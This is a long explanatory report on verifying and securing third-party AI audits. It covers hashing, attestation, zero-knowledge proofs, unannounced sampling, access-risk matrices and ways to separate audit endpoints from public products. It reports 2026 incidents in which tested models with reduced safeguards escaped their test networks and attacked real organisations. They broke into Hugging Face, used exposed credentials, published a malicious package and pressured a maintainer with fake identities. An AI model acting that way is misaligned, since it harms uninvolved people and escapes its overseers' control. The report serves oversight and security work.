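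Suppose the ordinary version scores 72% on routine biology questions and the helpful-only version scores 71%. If the helpful-only version succeeds on 40% of hazardous biology tasks, then 40% is a reasonable estimate of what the deployed model could do without its refusals. If the helpful-only version had scored only 60% on the routine questions, the 40% estimate would probably be too low.

The comparison on harmless tasks needs an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test assumes that two versions are equal until the data show otherwise, so a developer could pass by allowing very few questions. An equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least some margin, such as five points, and requires evidence that the difference is smaller. If both versions really score 50%, an auditor needs about 1,700 answers from each to show that they differ by less than five points, with a 5% error rate and 80%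 power. Giving both versions the same questions reduces this number, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

The weakest part of the check is the developer's record of how it made the helpful-only version, which the auditor usually can't verify. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators often receive model information they can't check. The comparison on harmless tasks also can't detect a loss of skill that affects only hazardous subjects. An auditor with fine-tuning access could test for this by training refusals out of the ordinary version. If the resulting model did much better on the hazardous tasks than the developer's helpful-only version, the developer would need to explain the difference.

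### Proofs that don't depend on behaviour

Behavioural tests can show only that two systems act alike on the questions asked. Cryptography and special hardware could give stronger evidence, but only if the developer cooperates.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The developer publishes the code at the time of the audit, which commits it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. If a dispute arises, an inspector with access to the stored weights can recompute the code. Even for a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, this takes only about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second.

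A fingerprint of the model's weights doesn't prove that the developer's computers are running those weights. It also changes if the developer stores the weights at lower precision to save money, so each version in use needs its own fingerprint. The instructions, classifiers and tool settings need fingerprints too, because the fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover them.

*Hardware attestation* can show what a computer is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it runs. (Developers can also use this hardware to keep data secret, which is a separate purpose.) An attested answer would work like this:

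1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the computer starts, the protected hardware records fingerprints of the software and the weights that it loads.
3. The auditor's computer asks for proof, and the chip signs a report containing those fingerprints.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.
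5. The auditor sends its questions over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment, so that no other machine can answer them.

The auditor never needs to see the weights. It only has to get the same fingerprints from the audit endpoint and the public product.

Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slowed Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on one Nvidia H100 chip. Output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, with 64 requests at once, and by about 15% with one request at a time. They consider the 3% figure more relevant because commercial services handle many requests together. However, the largest models run across many chips, so a test on a single chip doesn't establish how much attestation would slow them.

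Attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the security of the chip. Someone also has to inspect the attested software, since attestation only shows which program is running, and that program could treat auditors differently. Cai and colleagues therefore say that trust depends on open-source software and a way to verify the weights' fingerprints. An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. A developer could send auditors to attested machines and everyone else to unattested ones, so ordinary users need to be able to request the same proof.

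Attestation could in principle strengthen the developer's record of how it made a helpful-only model. If the developer did the extra training inside protected hardware, the chip could sign a statement that a particular program had turned one set of weights into another. The auditor would then know that the helpful-only model came from the deployed model, but not whether it had kept all of the deployed model's skills.

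A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an auditor check that an answer came from a particular set of weights without having to trust a chip. The developer commits to the weights by publishing a code derived from them. For each question, the developer runs the model and generates a proof that the answer follows from that question and the committed weights. The auditor can verify the proof without learning anything about the weights.

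The proof is hard to produce because it requires so much computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image-recognition model with 68 million weights. A language model has to make a prediction for every token, and even Llama 3 8B is more than 100 times larger than that image model. The 41-minute figure is out of date because researchers have since designed proof systems specifically for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that both zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware probably had to become more efficient before auditors could use them reliably at scale. Nobody appears to have published how much computation it takes to prove an answer from a model as large as GPT-6 Astra.

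Spot checks could make computationally intensive proofs more practical, just as they could help with checking token counts. The developer would fingerprint every answer but prove only a random sample that the auditor chose later. If a substitute model had written 1% of the answers, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the developer could not produce a valid proof for it.

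The proof must also cover the random choices that a model makes when it picks each token. Otherwise a developer could run the right model repeatedly and return the most reassuring answer. *DiFR* (2025) explains that many different processes can produce a similar spread of answers, but that a model's output is nearly determined once the *seed*, the number that sets those random choices, is fixed and known. This suggests an alternative that needs less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, in which someone trusted with the weights, perhaps a government institute, reruns a sample of requests with the same seeds and compares the results.

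Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof covers only the computation it describes. A proof about the model wouldn't show that the classifiers had run, that the tools had returned genuine results, or that the developer had sent other users' requests to the same model.

### Written statements and unannounced checks

For now, auditors depend mostly on what the developer tells them. Brundage and colleagues say current practice reaches at most the lowest of their assurance levels, and audits at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company. OpenAI recommends that reports of outside tests describe the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. Readers then learn what the auditor tested, but they still have to trust that the public received the same system.

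A written statement costs almost nothing, can cover every part of the system at once, and can describe things that no outside test would detect, such as how the developer trained the model. It also makes a named company responsible for a specific claim. But an honest statement can still be wrong. OpenAI, for example, discovered only later that its graders had seen some models' reasoning.

A developer can make its statement easier to check by including fingerprints of the weights and settings, listing every known difference between the audited system and the product, and promising to tell the auditor about changes. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For example, if a developer changed a classifier that the audit relied on, the finding would no longer count until someone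 reviewed the change.

Unannounced sampling through ordinary accounts gives the auditor evidence that doesn't come from the developer. The auditor can send the same questions through the audit endpoint, an ordinary account in the auditor's name, and an ordinary account with no visible connection to the auditor. If the two ordinary accounts give different results, the auditor's account may be getting special treatment. If their results match but the audit endpoint's differ, a difference in settings or versions is more likely.

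Surprise matters because a warning could change how a service behaves, which is why Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers during their study. Fang and colleagues tested 28 live endpoints on six platforms and found seven whose answers were inconsistent with the advertised models. A direct customer of OpenAI or Anthropic could run a similar check for little more than the price of the requests.

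The main weakness is that a company may recognise the auditor anyway, perhaps from payment details, network addresses or hundreds of questions about random numbers. It could then send the auditor's requests to the audited model and everyone else's to another one. Fang and colleagues designed their questions to look ordinary and let auditors generate new ones in private, but they acknowledge that their method offers no security against a company that recognises every question. Miao and colleagues leave this problem for future work. Zhang and colleagues point out that passing a check once doesn't prove much about later behaviour.

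Unannounced sampling through ordinary accounts probably still gives auditors the most assurance for the effort of any available method, and they can start without permission. A developer that knows about the sampling has to keep the product consistent for every user who might be an auditor, which is much harder than keeping an audit endpoint consistent for a week. But ordinary accounts reach only the safeguarded product. To verify results from a helpful-only model, auditors still need the developer's record of where that model came from.

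## What can leak or go wrong through audit access?

Most of what an auditor needs to see would also be valuable to others. Dangerous answers, trade secrets and details of the safeguards can leak as text. Someone can copy the model, or use it through an auditor's account. A model can also do damage on its own during tests without safeguards, which happened several times in 2026.

| What escapes | Who would gain | Access that makes it possible |
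|---|---|---|
| Hazardous answers in transcripts | People who want to cause harm but lack the knowledge | A helpful-only model, or the ordinary model with its classifiers off |
| Trade secrets | Competitors, including state-backed ones | Raw chains of thought, log-probabilities, training data, internal documents |
| Knowledge of how the safeguards work | Anyone who wants to get past them | Classifier responses, filter thresholds, the auditor's own record of weaknesses |
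| The model itself | States, competitors and criminals | The weights, or an auditor's credentials for someone who only wants to use the model |
| The actions of a tested model | Usually nobody, while outsiders bear the harm | Reduced safeguards, together with tools and a route to the internet |

Hazardous answers and harmful actions are both possible at AL1, the lowest access level.

### Transcripts and auditors' notes

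A developer can't take back a leaked transcript, and people can use it without access to the model. The auditor's notes can make the transcript more dangerous. When biology experts score a helpful-only model's answers, they separate the advice that would work from the mistakes. A novice with the same model couldn't do that, so a file of graded answers might be more useful to a novice than the model for the few tasks the file covers.

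Carelessness alone can cause a leak. Hurel and colleagues cite a company under contract to Anthropic that left a folder containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone. The contents weren't hazardous, and there was no evidence of malicious use, but the outcome could have been much worse if the folder had held biology transcripts.

Unlike a correct answer about a pathogen, knowledge of the safeguards goes out of date, because a developer can retrain a classifier once it learns of a weakness. A leak is most dangerous between the auditor's discovery and the developer's fix, when the auditor's notes list attacks that still work. Some of those attacks may also work on other companies' models, whose developers haven't seen the report.

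### What competitors could learn

The best-known distillation claims concern customers rather than auditors. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to distil its models. As Hurel and colleagues note, OpenAI alleged misuse of its programming interface, not illegal access. The US government said it was looking into distillation by Chinese firms, and Anthropic has made similar complaints. These claims suggest that competitors want the outputs, but don't show that any has obtained them through an audit.

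An audit endpoint could still be a better source than a customer account, because it may return the raw chain of thought. Audits can also produce a lot of text. The 1,300 or so transcripts that outside investigators read after the Hugging Face breach would total 1.3 billion tokens even if they averaged only one million each. Most audits produce far less, and a developer should notice if an auditor with a fixed set of tasks starts sending millions of unrelated questions.

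Log-probabilities can reveal one measure of a model's size. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens calculates a score for each from a much shorter list of internal numbers, perhaps a few thousand. Across all prompts, the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in that list, so a large enough collection of scores reveals the list's length.

Hurel and colleagues cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and others, as evidence that log-probabilities can leak details of a model. A competitor could use those details to estimate what the model costs to run, but couldn't rebuild the model from them. Reasoning text is probably the greater commercial risk, since a competitor can train on it directly. Where a developer already gives customers some log-probabilities, as OpenAI did in 2025, giving them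 to auditors adds little risk.

A competitor could also use training data and internal documents to try to learn how the developer built the model. Hurel and colleagues give the example of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. As an insider, he had a kind of access that few auditors ever get.

### Copying the model and borrowing it

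The nearest precedent for losing a whole model through outside access is the leak of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta distributed LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and blame human error, technical error and inadequate protection.

The researchers who received the weights kept them on their own machines, which is much riskier than most audit access. An auditor who queries a model through an endpoint never holds the weights. The leak is strong evidence against sending weights to a large group of approved people, but weak evidence against letting an auditor study them on the developer's computers.

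Unauthorized people can also use a model without having a copy of it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview. They gained access the day Anthropic announced it would release the model to a limited number of companies for testing. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documentation it had seen. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

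Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. It also reports that the group still had access to the model but hadn't used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of activity beyond that environment. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco) quotes the Financial Review as saying that AI companies often use contractors to test models, but that it wasn't clear which vendor was involved. This was therefore a reported misuse of a contractor's access, and may have had nothing to do with an audit.

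If the report is right, the group could use one of the most restricted models in the world from its first day. Anthropic could at least cut off the group's access once it knew where that access came from, whereas Meta had no way to do this with LLaMA.

### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to map such risks systematically in their May 2026 paper for RUSI. They consulted 39 people from AI developers, evaluation companies, cybersecurity, government and civil society, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and through individual consultations. Some of these people and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

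Google supported the project, though the paper's disclaimer says the views aren't necessarily Google's. A developer might benefit if outside access looked dangerous, but the paper calls for protections that fit each kind of audit, not for less access or blanket restrictions.

The paper sorts security risks into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights or distils the model.
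- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built a model to make a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone changes the model itself, for example by adding a hidden backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone uses prompts to get past the safeguards, leaving the model unchanged.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out through a mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an auditor's login.
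- **Access persistence:** a login keeps working after the audit should have ended.

Weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, is a possible outcome of these.

The matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a main route for the threat and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it helps only indirectly or a little. The paper calls these severity ratings, but as defined they measure how useful the access is to an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how many people it would hurt.

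Counting the ratings, including those for weaponisation, gives a rough picture:

| Access | High | Medium | Low | Where the rating is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's internals | 4 | 3 | 0 | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | 2 | 4 | 2 | Credential compromise, access persistence |
| Reading the model's internals | 2 | 4 | 0 | Model theft, accidental exposure |
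| Training data | 2 | 3 | 1 | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Querying the model | 1 | 4 | 2 | Safety bypass |
| Test data and results | 1 | 3 | 2 | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections | 1 | 1 | 0 | Access persistence |
| Settings and instructions | 0 | 4 | 1 | None |

Write access to internals ranks highest in risk because someone who can change the weights or safety controls can alter what the model does for everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas a jailbreak lasts only for a session. But auditors usually fine-tune a separate copy, so their changes would reach the public only if that copy were deployed or their access extended to the production weights.

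Hurel and colleagues rate plain querying and access to test data and results among the lowest risks overall. Someone who can only query a model can't change it or copy its weights directly. But querying gets a high rating for safety bypass, because jailbreaks work through prompts, and a medium rating for theft, because a model can be distilled from its outputs. On a simple count of the ratings, access to settings and instructions looks safer than either querying or access to test data and results.

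Hurel and colleagues say that test data and results contribute little to weaponisation, because they have in mind an attacker who uses a developer's threat models to choose targets. That rating seems too low, because graded answers from a helpful-only model would contribute much more. The matrix has no separate entry for helpful-only models, or for the ordinary model with its classifiers off.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative rather than conclusive, and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. They add that it is hard to tell which threats have occurred, because companies disclose few incidents. Many of their examples do not involve audits. For credential compromise, they cite thieves who in 2025 stole access tokens from a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft and used them to take data from its customers.

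The paper also lists misbehaviour by the model as a source of risk, alongside deliberate attacks and human error, but concentrates on what people do. Two months after it appeared, models under test caused the most serious incidents so far.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-known of these incidents happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test that did not involve an auditor. The company was testing how well several models could carry out advanced cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers that protect its public products. The models had no direct internet connection and could install software only through an internal service.

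The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained solutions to the test from a database. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. It later said they had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure.

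OpenAI had chances to prevent the breach. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind it had emerged more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, so the reduced safeguards were probably part of the cause. But a developer has to run tests with reduced safeguards to find out what its models can do, whether or not it lets auditors in, so refusing access to outsiders would not have prevented this breach.

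### The tests run by Irregular

Outside testing did lead to break-ins elsewhere. Irregular builds cybersecurity tests for several developers and helps run them. In its exercises, models had to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional company's network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

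Anthropic went looking for such cases after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and, on 30 July, disclosed three incidents in six of them. The models had their usual safety training but no classifiers or misuse monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what they did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
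- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public software library. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application. It then concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk, which Anthropic hadn't mentioned in its July account.

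OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July and disclosed it on 4 August. One of its models had exploited a real website that shared a name with the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was continuing. Meta disclosed its case the same week, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article that the office of US congressman Ted Lieu reposted.

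These cases may not be independent. According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, one incident involved several of Irregular's customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a fictional target with the same name as a real website, so those two cases probably came from the same faulty exercise. An auditor that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake with each developer's models.

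Anthropic and Irregular first described the problem as mainly one of configuration. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a secure environment, and Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this view, auditors can solve the problem by checking that their test networks are really closed.

Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it now says that its models reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and acted recklessly. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may have stopped partly by luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it.

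In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An auditor who removes the safeguards from such models relies heavily on the test environment to contain them, and the Hugging Face breach suggests that capable models can sometimes break out.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

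AISI had left the internet connection open so that its agents could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. The developers' cyber classifiers were also off. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, and the 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of the 122 runs.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Agents also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

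AISI made several errors. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement soon enough. It hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the connection. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so that mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

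AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, and AISI itself disclosed the incident. It found no real-world harm from the incident, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Auditors need to run some tests with internet access. Irregular argues, in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can underestimate how much a model could help them. OpenAI, AISI and Irregular have begun to change how they run such tests.

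### How often has audit access caused harm?

The public record contains very little about leaks. None of the examples that Hurel and colleagues give is a clear case of an auditor leaking hazardous transcripts, trade secrets or details of safeguards. LLaMA leaked after its release to researchers, and the vendor in the Mythos Preview report may not have been an auditor. But the lack of clear cases is weak evidence that auditors keep secrets well. Someone who copies a transcript leaves the original in place, so the auditor and the developer may not notice, and there is no comprehensive system for reporting such incidents publicly.

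Harmful actions by models are easier to detect, and outside testing has clearly contributed to some. The confirmed harm from outside testing comes from Irregular's test environments. How much of this counts as harm from audit access depends on the definition. Anthropic's four incidents happened during its regular pre-release tests, in an environment that Irregular supplied. Nobody misused an auditor's credentials, and similar mistakes could have happened in an environment Anthropic had built itself.

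The published figures give very different rates:

| Tests reviewed | Runs | Runs with an incident | Share | What counted as an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | Unsanctioned action on the live internet |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 21% | The same |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | The same |
| Anthropic, first review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems |

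AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates measure different things. AISI counted attempts as well as successes, in a hard exercise where every agent had internet access. Anthropic counted only break-ins, across a huge number of runs in which a model could have obtained access but often may not have. If AISI had counted only demonstrated harm, its rate would be zero. Even so, zero in 122 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. AISI's runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind.

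Any count of incidents is probably too low because some are undisclosed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found no incidents until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Its first review missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR.

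Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's models, although a search that caught only half of all incidents would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. If the search always missed one kind of incident, finding these four again wouldn't reveal that.

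Much less is known about other organisations. AISI was still checking its past tests for similar behaviour when it published its report. The outside review of the Hugging Face breach covered only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), although the underlying behaviour dated from May. Irregular's own audit was still under way when it said that it had no active issues. One critic told The Record that outsiders could not test anything in the company's account.

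The publicity could also make the problem look more widespread than it is, because several of the disclosures may trace back to one exercise. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they didn't establish an industry pattern. Nobody has published how many tests were run with safeguards off, which is needed to calculate an industry-wide rate. The known cases do show that such tests can harm people who have no part in them, and that the testers may not find out for months.

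## How is audit access kept technically separate from the public product?

A developer can separate audit access from public access through the software that serves the model, a second model, or the model's own weights. The choice matters most when the separation fails, because each method then exposes different things.

### The same weights with different settings

The *serving layer* is the software that receives requests and passes them to the model. Each request carries a credential, usually a secret key that identifies the account. The serving layer uses the key to look up the account's settings, such as those of an audit endpoint, and applies the matching filters.

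Running a classifier in observation-only mode is useful for audits. OpenAI used this mode when it tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would attack off-limits targets. If the classifier records what it would have blocked, an auditor can learn from a single run both what the model does and where the public product would have stopped it.

OpenAI also applies stricter settings to accounts it considers high-risk. It plans to give defenders more of Astra's cybersecurity ability through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The exploit-development scores it published for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access rather than the default product. OpenAI doesn't say whether Daybreak Blue and the default product use the same weights.

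Separating audit access at the serving layer takes few resources and lets the auditor test the deployed weights. But only a setting keeps ordinary customers from reaching the unfiltered model, and people sometimes misconfigure settings. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company is building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

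### A second model on its own servers

A helpful-only model has its own weights, so the developer can put it on separate servers, with credentials that work nowhere else. A mistake in the public product's settings then can't expose the model, because the public servers don't hold its weights.

Running a separate model for auditors takes extra hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Holding a second model of that size takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and they may sit idle between audits. The developer could instead store only the audit model's differences from the ordinary model and load them onto shared servers when an auditor connects, but then a wrong setting could again expose the audit model to the public.

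A second model also creates another set of weights that could be stolen. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and has set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It made these changes to improve its security generally, but they matter at least as much for a helpful-only model as for the ordinary one.

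### Capabilities that can be locked or removed

Researchers have also trained access restrictions into a model's weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They did this to study how well testers can uncover hidden abilities, but a developer could in principle give the password only to auditors.

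Another approach confines a capability to particular weights so that the developer can delete them. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, does this during training. For each training example, a computer calculates a gradient, which indicates how changing each weight would affect the model's error. Ordinary training uses the gradient to adjust every weight. Gradient routing first multiplies it by a mask that depends on the example:

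new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

For text about a hazardous subject, the mask can be 1 for a reserved group of weights and 0 for the others. Only the reserved weights then learn from that text. After training, the developer sets them to zero to make the public version and keeps the full version for auditors.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, using 20 words or parts of words connected with virology to decide which gradients to mask. When they deleted the reserved part, the model became much worse at predicting text about hazardous biology, but only slightly worse at predicting ordinary educational text. This happened even though they had labelled only a small part of the relevant material. They think this is because, once some weights specialise in a subject, the model tends to use and update them for unlabelled text on that subject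 too.

Nobody can label a whole training set perfectly. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a training method called selective gradient masking on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They confined biology knowledge to reserved weights, then removed those weights. When some labels were wrong, this gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping the rest than leaving the labelled biology text out of training.

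In general, these locks can restrain ordinary users but don't reliably stop someone who has the weights and can retrain them. However, removed knowledge takes more work to restore than hidden knowledge.

Removable weights would help match an auditor's model to the public one, because the two versions would be identical except for the deleted part. But the auditor's version could still refuse to answer, since gradient routing concentrates knowledge in particular weights and doesn't remove refusal training. Developers also have to plan for gradient routing before training begins. And a model with a trillion weights would be about 4,000 times larger than the one Shilov and colleagues tested, so their result is only weak evidence about the largest models.

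### How each boundary fails

| Boundary | How it can fail | What the failure exposes | How the developer can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving layer | A wrong setting gives customers an auditor's access, or a thief uses an auditor's key | Answers that classifiers would have blocked, though trained refusals still apply | Correct the setting or cancel the key |
| Separate weights | A thief uses the key or copies the weights, or staff load the wrong model onto public servers | Answers to almost any request | Cancel the key or reload the right model; a copied model is gone for good |
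| Locked capability | The password leaks | The locked capability, for anyone who can use the public model | Block the password with a filter, then retrain the model |
| Removable capability | The full version leaks, or some of the knowledge was stored outside the reserved weights | The full capability, or whatever was left in the public version | Cancel access to the full version, or remove the remaining knowledge and replace the public version |

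Everyday mistakes are more likely to expose audit access controlled in the serving layer than a separate set of weights, but they are easier to reverse, and losing the weights would be worse. The serving layer is therefore probably the better choice for an auditor who only needs the classifiers off, because a helpful-only model would add risk without helping to answer the auditor's question. An auditor who needs to get past trained refusals currently has to use separate weights.

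A password lock looks like the weakest option for audits because every public user would have a model containing the locked capability, and one leaked password would work for all of them.

### Controls on the endpoint

None of these boundaries protects against an auditor's login in the wrong hands. As Charnock and colleagues point out, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack, and so could anyone who stole an honest evaluator's credentials. Developers and auditors therefore need other controls:

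| Control | Main risk it reduces | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that expire | Someone using a login after the audit or after a theft | Misuse before the expiry date |
| Least privilege (only the access that the task needs) | A stolen login reaching other models, tools or documents | Misuse of the access that the task does need |
| Logging | Misuse that nobody notices or can reconstruct | The misuse itself, unless someone is watching |
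| Limits on volume | Copying the model by collecting its answers | Someone obtaining a few dangerous answers |
| Sealed network | The tested model attacking outside systems | Leaks by people |
| No-export workspace | Someone copying transcripts or weights | Someone remembering or photographing what they read |
| Zero data retention | The auditor's test questions ending up in the developer's records | The developer's systems processing the questions in the first place |

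Shorter-lived credentials can reduce exposure considerably. If a thief is equally likely to steal a key at any time during its life, a 30-day key has 15 days left on average, while a key the auditor renews daily has 12 hours. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that disable themselves, which also means nobody has to remember to close them. They recommend separating duties as well, so that the person who approves an auditor's access doesn't create the account.

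A limit on volume should cap the total number of tokens as well as the rate. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach could use 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a thief could use up a five-million-token allowance in less than a second, but the total cap would prevent any further use. The developer should set the cap for each project, since a tight one can make the model look weaker than it is.

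In a no-export workspace, the auditor works on the developer's machines and can't take files away. Tlaie and Farrell use the term *de facto white-box access* for access that lets an auditor run any process on a model but not copy its weights. They would prefer auditors to work at the developer's offices, but considered this not feasible in 2025. For sensitive documents, Charnock and colleagues point to review rooms, escorts and staff screening, which other industries already use.

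Hurel and colleagues list a set of technical, a set of procedural and a set of contractual controls for each of seven risk categories. Developers are solely responsible for eight of these 21 sets, including all seven technical sets, and share responsibility for the other 13 with auditors. Giving developers sole responsibility for technical controls seems reasonable for the endpoint, which only they can configure, but it fits less well where auditors build their own test environments, as Irregular did. None of the seven categories covers harmful actions by the tested model, which a sealed network is meant to contain.

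### Zero data retention and the need for logs

Zero data retention keeps the auditor's questions out of a later model's training. It also prevents staff from improving the model only on those questions without making it safer in general.

This protection depends on the developer keeping its promise, because the questions still pass through its computers in readable form. It also may not cover every endpoint, as with METR's access to the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

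Security staff need to know what a person asked a helpful-only model to find out whether that person is misusing it. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and auditors log and review sessions to prevent theft of the model, and that developers review patterns of queries. Logs are also useful long after a test. For example, Anthropic could search for further break-ins only because someone had kept the old transcripts.

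There are several partial solutions:

- **The developer keeps only metadata.** It records the account, the time and the number of tokens. This can reveal a stolen login that is sending far too many requests, but not what the thief asked.
- **The auditor keeps the full log.** The developer receives a cryptographic fingerprint of each transcript, so it can detect later changes. If there's an incident, the auditor opens the relevant part of the log to investigators. This doesn't work well if the auditor is the suspect and refuses, or has deleted the file.
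- **An automated monitor reads and discards the text.** It stores only alerts. The developer can then stop obvious misuse without keeping every question, though an alert may have to include some of the text before staff can judge it.

Metadata and an auditor's log are probably enough when the audit is a set of written questions, because the model can't act on anything. An agent with tools also needs live monitoring. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to do this themselves, monitoring the model's thinking, actions and network activity. The full record can then stay with the auditor, but if the monitor is a commercial model, the auditor has to check its provider's retention policy.

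### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Trusted execution environments could avoid part of this conflict, because they can hide data from the machine's owner. The developer and the auditor first agree on a test program. The developer then submits the model's weights and the auditor submits questions, both encrypted so that neither side can see the other's data. The hardware decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the program, and releases only the agreed results.

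OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI and described the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024). The pilot used GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, so it tested the procedure without putting a valuable model at risk. Charnock and colleagues, citing OpenMined's work, note the practical drawback that all parties have to be online at the same time.

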